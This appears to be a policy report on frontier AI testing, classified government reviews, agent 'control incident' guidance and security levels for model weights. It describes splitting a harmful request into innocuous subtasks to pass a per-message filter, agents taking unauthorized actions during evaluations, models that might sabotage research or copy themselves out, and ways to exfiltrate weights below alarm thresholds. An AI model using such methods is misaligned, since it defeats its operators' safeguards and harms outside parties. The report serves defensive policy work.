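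Even for an unchanged model, failing to find a weakness is poor evidence that none exists. Suppose one attempt in 200 would get past a model's safeguards. Testers who make 300 independent attempts have about a 22 percent chance of seeing every one fail, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has more than a 99 percent chance of at least one success. These figures assume that the testers are trying the right kind of attack. If they have not thought of the method that works, they will learn little from more attempts with other methods.

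Failed tests of what a model can do are also hard to interpret. If government chemists cannot get useful help from a model without safeguards, the model may be unable to give it, or the chemists may have asked badly, run out of time or lacked software that would have let the model work through the problem in steps. A success does prove that the model has the ability under the conditions of the test.

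Test conditions can also exaggerate the danger. AISI's testers could read internal material and keep going after setting off alarms. An outside attacker could do neither, and would have found some of the flaws much harder to reach. A report is more useful if it gives the effort and access behind each result, such as "four specialists with internal documents needed three weeks", instead of only "passed" or "failed".

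### When tests reach outside systems

Testing AI agents can also cause harm. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In each, an agent took unauthorized actions during training or evaluation, and about half affected an outside party. He believes the true number is above 80. His company sells security services, and others might count the incidents differently, but even the disclosed cases are too many to blame on a single bad setup.

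In a joint test, each organization may assume that the other has closed the internet connection. In some of Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner left the test machines online, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The simplest precaution is to make one person responsible for the network and have someone else check it before the agent starts.

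In October, the NSA, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

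The agencies want operators to prepare for a test by giving an agent only the access its task requires, using disposable computers, and letting it reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. Operators should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators should also attack their own controls before relying on them, bring in independent outside evaluators, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes a further condition, that operators should use AI systems to red-team the controls only where a stray action "could not result in harm to critical systems".

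During the test, operators should watch the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the computers and network around it, and keep the logs where the agent cannot alter them. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if the agent touches something outside its limits. If the agent crosses those limits, they should shut it down, pause similar agents, cancel any passwords or keys it obtained, and preserve the evidence. Before restarting, they should confirm that the shutdown controls and monitors work, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the repaired controls would have stopped it.

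The agencies also want operators to tell the owners of any affected system, including one that the agent only passed through to reach another target. Once operators have met any legal duty to report, the agencies ask them to voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Prompt notice would be an improvement on a case cited by the Mitiga executive, in which OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

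He criticizes the practices for offering little to a business that suddenly finds someone else's agent in its systems, because they are written for organizations that train or evaluate agents. His second criticism is that the monitoring layers the agencies name do not include the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. A company that was attacked would have its own record of those, independent of what the agent or its developer reported.

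The definition of a control incident may also exclude some harm caused by red-teaming, because the agencies treat an action as "instructed" if an adversary tricked the agent into it. If a government tester hijacks an agent and the agent then damages an outside company's computers, the event may not count as a control incident, although it could still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A testing agreement should therefore require the same shutdown and notice however the event is classified. NIST is still developing its advice and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is considering separate guidance for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and for harm from misuse or malfunction.

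## Classified testing and what company staff may learn from it

The government testers who found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent could tell OpenAI's engineers about them, but testers may not be free to do that after a classified test. Many of the engineers who could fix a flaw have no clearance, and an official who gave them the details without permission could face prosecution. Trump made classified tests part of his policy on frontier models in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, three days before he signed NSPM-11.

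### What has to stay secret

A test of an AI model has questions, correct answers and sometimes a target, such as a network for the model to attack. Officials may have reason to classify any of these.

A test question can reveal what the government knows. If only the NSA knows about a flaw in a certain router, a question about exploiting it would expose the flaw to anyone who read it. Testers also withhold questions, even on unclassified tests, to prevent overfitting, which means that a model does well on those questions without having the general ability. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale's head of policy said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

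In tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons, the main problem is protecting the answers, because even telling company staff that the model's description of a warhead is wrong reveals a little about what is right.

Foreign targets are secret because a warning would let their owners improve their defenses. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials had been using Anthropic's Mythos to see whether it could hack into highly protected foreign networks. When the target is one of the government's own networks, publishing the result would show foreign hackers where to attack.

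### The order of June 2

Trump had planned to sign an order on AI in May but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he "didn't like aspects of it". Section 3 of the order he signed in June gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security until August 1 to set up a system for testing new models. The Secretary of War was to act through the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

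First, the agencies develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant and the director of CISA. Trump did not define the term any further. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies.

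Next, the developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes this as the period before public release, but the order places it before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier. In April, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos to selected partners so they could strengthen their defenses before it became more widely available.

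The government must accept "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. These rules matter to the developer because a government employee could also steal a model.

Finally, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that should get help with security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

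Developers can decline all of this. The order says that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized this voluntary design. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a developer that takes part may face closer questioning about its training data and red-teaming results, and that a government store of such details would attract hackers.

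### The August framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House briefed companies on August 4. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, and the White House has not published them.

The reviews cover only the top models from US developers, according to a Politico report relayed by Semafor. The White House also told developers that it would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This gap is strange from a security point of view, because a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release. Still, a 30-day private review is awkward for a model that its developer intends to give to everyone.

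Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". His statement confirms that a review took place, but not how long it lasted, what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

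The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. By early September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

### The NSA as tester and customer

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), such access could mean using a service that the company hosts, running a model on government computers, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether the voluntary program was fully running or whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

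Kosiba was speaking for the NSA, which tests models and also wants to acquire the best ones faster. General Rudd, the agency's director, has set up a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on top-secret networks. The NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the task force's technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

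These two roles can complement each other, because people who use a model every day learn its weaknesses. But a developer also has reason to ask what will happen to a model after the test, since an agency that breaks into foreign networks might find the model's hacking ability useful. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model, but any such limits are in the unpublished framework or in private agreements.

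The relationship can also break down for reasons unrelated to testing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June, during a supply-chain dispute between the government and Anthropic.

### One finding, from the test to the engineer

In this invented example, a developer gives the NSA an unreleased model 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. On day 10, a tester gets the model to write a working attack on a control system used aboard foreign warships. The model refuses when he asks directly, so he splits the job into eleven small programming tasks that each look harmless. The company's filter reads one message at a time and lets all eleven through.

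The repair is to have the filter read the conversation as a whole. That sentence contains no secret, but the tester's report also names the warships and explains the flaw in their software, so the NSA classifies the report as Secret.

| Part of the finding | Why officials might classify it | Does the engineer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The warships' control system | It shows whom the NSA is targeting | No |
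| The flaw in that system | Its owner would fix it | No |
| How the tester divided the request | It may resemble the NSA's own methods | Yes |
| The full transcript | It contains all of the above | It would help her reproduce the attack |
| The model version and success rate | Usually no reason | Yes |

On day 14 the report is ready for the company. If its security chief has a clearance, he can read the report in a suitable secure room. The engineer who maintains the filter has no clearance, so he may not tell her about the eleven tasks unless the NSA agrees. If he says only that the filter has a weakness against cyberattacks, she has to test every trick she can think of and may fix a different weakness. Requesting a clearance for her now would not help, because an average Secret case takes 197 days, more than six times the whole review period.

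If nobody at the company has a clearance, nobody there can read the report. On day 30 the developer may release the model without knowing that anything needed repair. Trump told officials in the order to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but he set no deadline and did not require them to share enough to fix a fault.

If the model finds a flaw in a common web server, the server's maker, not the AI company, has to fix it. Trump ordered the creation of a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check such flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for it. The NSA may also want to keep a flaw secret to use against a foreign network, in which case it would not tell the maker.

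### Ways to get the finding to her

#### Cleared liaison staff

A company can keep a few engineers with security clearances as liaisons, who read classified reports and guide their colleagues' work. This works best if the liaisons can fix the reported problems themselves. A liaison who is a lawyer or former intelligence officer may not recognize which detail the filter team needs.

A company that relies on a liaison has to wait months for his security clearance and find him a place to read classified material. The NSA must also tell him what he may pass on, since even an instruction to "read the whole conversation" reveals part of the finding. His colleagues must then change a product without knowing why, which makes mistakes more likely. If the company has only two or three liaisons, the work also stops when they are ill or leave. No developer has publicly described a liaison passing a classified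 test result to uncleared engineers.

#### A summary at a lower classification

The NSA could instead write a summary without the secrets, such as "the filter misses harmful requests that a user spreads over several messages". The engineer could start work the same day. Agency staff would need time to write the summary, and an official would need time to approve it. The engineer would also get less detail, and a cautious official may remove so much that the remaining advice is useless.

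Public guidance is the nearest example of sharing lessons from such testing. In October, the NSA, NIST and CISA published ten practices on AI agents. CAISI drew on its experience of running secure tests of frontier models for these practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance explains how to contain an agent but doesn't identify which models had misbehaved in which tests.

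In December the NSA advised agencies on protecting their encryption after AI companies reported new weaknesses. It told the agencies what to upgrade and advised them to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The findings came from the companies rather than a secret test, but an administrator could follow the advice without understanding the mathematics behind it.

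#### A filter or a score

The best real example of this approach is the nuclear filter, which Anthropic's staff built from a list of warning signs instead of the weapons secrets. But that work followed a year of joint tests, so the method is too slow for a flaw found on day 10 of 30. A filter can also leak information, because someone who sends it thousands of questions and records which ones it blocks may learn which subjects the government considers sensitive.

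A score is quicker to share. In July NIST launched a program that tests models on data it keeps sequestered. The engineer gets a score without seeing the questions, but she can learn little from it about what to repair. DualChem has 600 questions. On a test of that length, a repair that corrected three answers would raise the score by half a percentage point, which she could easily mistake for chance.

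A narrower result would help more. After she changes the filter, the NSA's tester could repeat the eleven tasks, with some variations, and tell her whether the filter stopped them.

#### Company staff in a government enclave

An enclave is a closed network, usually in guarded rooms, that the government uses for classified work. Cleared engineers from the company could sit with the testers there, watch the attack and try fixes on a copy of the model. They would see the whole finding, so nobody would have to summarize it for them.

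The most expensive route is to have company engineers repair the model inside a classified enclave. The engineers need clearances, and the government needs enough computing power to run the model. In May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a shortage of chips had hampered the CIA, the NSA and other agencies in testing or using the newest models on classified cloud networks. An engineer who traveled to the enclave might therefore find only last year's model there. Officials would also have to check her repair for secrets before she took it back to the company. Her uncleared colleagues would then have to maintain code whose purpose she could not fully explain to them.

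CAISSI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings, and Rudd's task force plans to run commercial models on secret networks. Public accounts of these arrangements do not describe company engineers working alongside the models.

For most flaws, a short summary followed by a repeat of the attack seems best, because the summary can reach an uncleared engineer within 30 days. The NSA could make this routine if its testers first wrote the repair advice on a separate unclassified page, then put the target and transcript in a classified annex. Enclave work makes more sense when the method itself is secret and the engineer cannot repair the fault without seeing it.

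### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Rudd. Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of new models before release, and an alarming result supported his argument.

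The NSA has not confirmed the account, and both it and Anthropic declined to comment. An unnamed official gave a more modest version in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested highly secure government systems together, and that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Finding a vulnerability can mean only noticing an outdated program on a server, which is far short of using that program to break in and read the server's files.

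Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later warned readers not to take the claim literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that by then, people on social media had turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. The event was a test of the agency's own defenses, not a break-in by outsiders.

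Joshi was also guessing about the conditions. The public has only a senator's memory of a conversation and an anonymous correction. To judge the result, an outsider would need to know whether Mythos started outside the networks or with a working password, how much people helped it, how many systems it attacked and what it reached. Rudd could probably disclose most of this without naming a system or describing a flaw.

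More than 100 outside cybersecurity specialists wrote to the administration in June that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". Their view is useful evidence about the models, but it was based only on what they had seen of such models in their own work, and they could not check what happened on the classified networks.

The flaws in this test were in government systems, so the people who had to fix them would normally have had clearances already. An engineer's lack of clearance becomes a problem when the flaw is in the company's product.

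### Objections to the secrecy

Critics object that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that nobody outside the process can catch errors. A dangerous model escapes review if the threshold is too high. If it is too low, testers spend their time on low-risk models, whose developers may delay releases unnecessarily.

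The argument for secrecy is that publishing the test would show attackers which methods the government looks for and help developers train their models to pass. This is a good reason to hide the questions, answers and targets, but a much weaker reason to hide the rest of the framework. For example, the NSA could announce that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, while keeping the test network and tasks secret.

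A Semafor columnist offers a different defense, that the science is too young for the government to have much of a test to hide. He thinks early access is valuable mainly because it gives officials a head start on new hacking abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. He may be right about the state of the science, but if the framework contains so little, publishing its general rules would also do little harm.

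#### Who could check the NSA's work

Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. These nonprofit centers already have secure buildings and government contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, and centers that rely on the Defense Department may hesitate to criticize one of its agencies. But a second group of cleared experts would be more likely to notice a badly designed test than the people who designed it.

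CAISSI might have provided some public balance to the NSA, but it has stopped publishing its research. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described that request anonymously. Supporters of the arrangement say it could bring the center more influence and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, wants officials to explain such decisions publicly because of their consequences.

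#### Companies with cleared staff

Secrecy also favors companies that already have cleared staff, and large companies with defense contracts are the most likely to have them. If two developers submitted equally flawed models, the one with a cleared engineer might learn what was wrong while the other received only a score. A company that the White House did not brief in August is even worse off, because it must decide whether to volunteer for a process whose rules it has not seen.

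Defenders can answer that no company needs a license, so a small developer can release its model without a clearance or a review. This addresses the fear that a secret test could keep the company out of the market, at least under this order, but it does not protect customers who then use a model with a flaw that the government knows about and the developer does not. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up a substantial system for classified tests and reviews before release.

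Choosing trusted partners can give some users a similar advantage over others. A bank with early access to a strong model can find and fix holes in its systems before criminals get similar tools, while a rival bank has to wait. Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish selection criteria based on what an organization does. A rejected bank or utility could then see which condition it had failed to meet, without the government having to reveal anything about the tests.

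## Protecting a data center that holds frontier models

A frontier model runs in a data center, a building full of specialized chips called accelerators. In NSPM-11, Trump offered help with the physical and cyber security of these buildings. What help they need depends partly on what an attacker could take or damage there.

The model's weights are the most attractive target because they contain the result of all the data, computing power and research that went into training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets, since they form a very large file that few people need to read in full. Training code and research methods take up far less space, and an engineer can memorize a good idea. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*,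 warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these ideas.

An attacker may also want to damage a model. They could tamper with a training run to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model receives a certain signal. They could also shut down the cooling, which could cut off every customer who relies on the model. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft of the weights, so a company could follow all its advice and still be vulnerable to sabotage.

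### The five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection needed against one of these groups. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it.

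| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
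| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company could meet it and still lose its weights to one dishonest employee. The layers at higher levels count as independent only if one still holds after another fails, so eight locks that open with the same administrator's password count as one layer.

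RAND makes weaker claims about the highest security levels. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is designed for, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### The SL5 standard

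The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard came out in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. They want a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding it needs to.

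The first draft covers the security of model weights, research methods, the data that goes into a model, and the answers that come out, as well as the model's integrity and availability. It also treats an AI model as a possible insider threat, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the data center. The draft has no measures designed only for that threat, though many defenses against spies would also help.

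The design puts one closed network inside another. The outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside system, and most research happens there. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Researchers on the outer network can send questions to a model in an enclave and receive answers, but they can't open its files.

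Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an addition to NIST's general catalog of security controls, so a company that already uses the catalog can see what it would have to change. They credit senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI with contributions, but say this doesn't imply endorsement. The draft's one obvious weakness is that a company's own security chief would certify its buildings and would have good reason to pass them. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

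### What level companies meet now

No dated public estimate that assigns a level to a particular company has come to light. The available judgments are less direct:

- In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for anyone.
- In 2025 Nevo wrote that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.
- Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which is undated, that AI data centers were "not on track" to withstand advanced state attackers.
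- Lisa Thiergart, in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

Thiergart expected the use of laptops to decline, but a company that still allowed it would fail SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind's published plan aimed only at SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. DeepMind may have done better than it promised.

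Based on these judgments, SL5 is very unlikely and SL4 is doubtful, but either SL2 or SL3 could be right. The outside researchers' break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 counts against SL3, but the company has since moved many engineers to security work, so older estimates may be too low for OpenAI.

### The layers of defense

#### Site and staff access

Guards, locks and escorts stop people from walking in and removing a drive or planting a device. Such devices can be hard to spot. RAND mentions, for example, a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

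Under the SL5 draft, a company would build its protected areas to much the same rules as a SCIF. These areas would have no windows unless safety codes required them, and staff could not bring in phones or other wireless devices. People would enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. At least two authorized people would always be present, and anyone who had not passed the company's strictest vetting, including repair technicians, would need an escort.

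Physical security is the most mature layer of protection because governments have built secure rooms for decades. They have less experience applying the rules for those rooms to an entire AI data center, and locked doors will not stop an armed break-in or military takeover, both of which RAND includes in its list of attacks.

#### Hardware supply chain

An attacker can tamper with a part before it reaches the building. IAPS is concerned about chips, cables, and cooling and power equipment, particularly from China. A company can X-ray parts, test them electrically and check that its accelerators refuse software without a valid digital signature. It can also buy important equipment from two manufacturers. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want traffic between buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

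These methods don't work well on large numbers of parts. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 accelerators in a delivery of 100,000, and the company tests a random 1,000. The chance that the sample contains even one altered chip is just under 10 percent, and the test still has to detect the alteration. A buyer also has little power to demand better chips when only a few firms make them. Security features have to go into a chip's design years before delivery, so asking for them after the chips go on sale is too late.

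Attackers can also compromise the supply chain by planting harmful examples in training data. Under the SL5 draft, outside data stays in a separate area until software has screened it and, in doubtful cases, a person has reviewed it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The integrity of a training run is therefore less well protected than the secrecy of the weights.

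#### Management networks

Servers commonly contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator remotely restart the machine or replace its firmware (the software built into hardware). Anyone who takes over the network connecting these controllers may be able to control the whole cluster. IAPS adds that a thief could send weights out through this network instead of the main one, which the company probably watches more closely.

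The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards, recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive in the building. That means isolating it, restricting who can reach the controllers, monitoring it where possible and vetting firmware suppliers. Most of this is established practice that a company could adopt now. Securing firmware is harder because the company often can't inspect the vendor's code.

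#### Encryption while data is in use

Companies routinely encrypt files on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt a model's weights to compute with them, and an attacker who controls the surrounding server could copy them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip must first prove with a digital signature that it is genuine and running approved firmware. It then receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them in memory that the rest of the server can't read, and encrypts any results before sending them out.

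In 2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND considered it too immature for everyday use. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues could describe commercial versions, though these still had serious gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's defenses can weaken the Blackwell chip's too. Manufacturers also don't claim to stop physical attacks on the chip.

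Even approved software could leak the weights. An attacker might combine several permitted operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that sends out secret data. Researchers have proposed that the firmware check the order of operations, or that operations be bundled into larger blocks that engineers have examined as a whole. It is still unclear whether either method will work for ordinary training.

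#### Limits on outgoing traffic

Because model weights are large, limiting how fast data can leave the enclave that holds them slows down an attacker who has got through every other layer. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker could change a software setting.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

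A thief can reduce the amount of data that has to leave each site. Companies often round a model's parameters from 16 bits to fewer, which loses some accuracy but makes the model cheaper to run. Rounding to 4 bits would shrink the stolen file from two terabytes to half a terabyte. If the company keeps copies at four sites, each with its own limit on outgoing data, the thief can also take a different quarter of the file from each.

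| Limit at each site | Full file, one site | Compressed file, one site | Compressed file, split across four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | Under 3 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 0.1 megabits a second | 5 years | 15 months | 4 months |

Sending the file slowly helps a thief avoid alarms. If an alarm sounds when more than 50 gigabytes leave in a day, the thief can send 10 gigabytes a day and finish sending the compressed file in 50 days. If the connection is limited to 1 megabit a second, no more than 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day, so that alarm would never sound. To detect the theft, the company would need to compare the total sent over several months with what its staff and customers had legitimately requested.

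Months may not be long enough to catch an intruder. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. To make the theft of the compressed file through four sites take five years, the company would have to limit each site to about 6 kilobits a second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. The SL5 draft leaves the limit to each company, which should base it on the smallest version of the model worth stealing and the combined capacity of every exit.

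Such a low limit would be unworkable for a popular chatbot. Models produce text in tokens, or pieces of words, and an English token takes up roughly four bytes. A service that sends out a million tokens a second therefore needs about 32 megabits a second, enough to transfer the full file in under six days. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit assumes that a model is much larger than the output it has to send, and that a company needs other controls if this isn't so. The limit works much better for a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

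This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and badly hamper legitimate work. A hardware limit is technically simple, but there is little public evidence of how well one protects a frontier model. It also doesn't protect training code, which is small enough to be sent out quickly despite the limit, or stop a person from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

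#### Electromagnetic leakage

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and draws slightly different amounts of power depending on what it is doing. In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures these changes with sensitive instruments and can sometimes work out secrets from them. The most likely target is an encryption key. Limits on outgoing data don't protect keys, because even at 1 megabit a second, a 256-bit key would leave in less than a thousandth of a second. The attacker could then decrypt a copy of the weights stolen elsewhere, perhaps from one of the drives that the SL5 draft requires for large transfers between enclaves.

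In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for metal shielding around the protected area, filters on its power supply, and shielded racks for the machines that process the weights. The racks must reduce the power of signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send a message.

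Governments have long shielded rooms for classified work, so the basic methods are mature, but data-center standards seldom require enough shielding. IAPS thinks current AI chips are probably poorly defended, and their secret designs make this hard for independent researchers to check. Experts gave RAND very different answers about how practical these attacks are. A company would be wise to fix its management network before paying for shielded racks, unless it has reason to expect to be targeted by a state's best spies.

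### Gaps in existing standards

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including NIST's, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found the standards sound for the ordinary systems they were written for, but inadequate in an AI data center for management networks, hardware, electromagnetic leakage and what happens inside the training cluster.

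Most companies inspect traffic as it enters or leaves the building. During training, however, accelerators exchange enormous amounts of data over networks that often have no point where a security tool could inspect it. An intruder who is already inside therefore has a better chance of moving around unnoticed.

Existing standards also give too little guidance on checkpoints, the portable copies of an unfinished model that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. A stolen checkpoint may be almost as useful to a thief as the final weights, and altering one could corrupt the rest of the training run. The foundation recommends guarding checkpoint storage as closely as the company's most privileged systems.

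Responding to an attack is harder too. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and shutting down a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time. A manager who sees an ambiguous warning during a long training run will be tempted to let the run continue. The foundation wants companies to agree on names for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, and to plan their responses beforehand.

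Until a dedicated standard exists, it recommends adding AI-specific rules to NIST's existing controls. Thiergart and colleagues made the same recommendation a month later. In July NIST published a draft of its own, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which divides a data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, and examines the threats to them. The draft was open for comment until September 25. It leaves the site, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to separate work.

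### What tight security costs researchers

A researcher who studies how a model works may want to change a line of code, run it on the weights and see the result a minute later. The SL5 draft bans this kind of interactive coding in weight enclaves, where every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs. If approval took two hours, someone who now tries 20 changes a day, one after another, could try only about four. Researchers could still experiment quickly on the outer network, but without direct access to the most sensitive weights.

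Training across several sites would suffer more. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers between buildings have to travel on encrypted drives. Accelerators that train a model together normally exchange updates far more often than a courier could deliver them. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest training that exchanges updates once a day, but they admit that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. A developer that couldn't train its next model in one building would have to change its training methods or accept weaker security.

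RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Well-designed software could let more people use the weights without being able to copy them.

Tight security can conflict with keeping a service running. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. A hospital that depended on the model might accept a slightly higher risk of theft to avoid a long outage.

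To limit these drawbacks, Nevo proposes developing the tools now and using the strictest ones only when a model becomes important enough. Researchers can work without the strictest tools until then, but the buildings and chips have to be ready years ahead. If a company discovers after training that a model needs SL5, it may have to protect that model with its existing defenses for up to six months.

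## What government can add to data-center security

An AI company can buy most of the defenses in a secure data center, but it can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages or bar a suspect supplier from the whole industry. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump let officials offer AI companies help of this kind, including technical support like the support the government gives defense contractors. The NSA's existing program for those contractors gives the clearest idea of what this might involve.

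### The program for defense contractors

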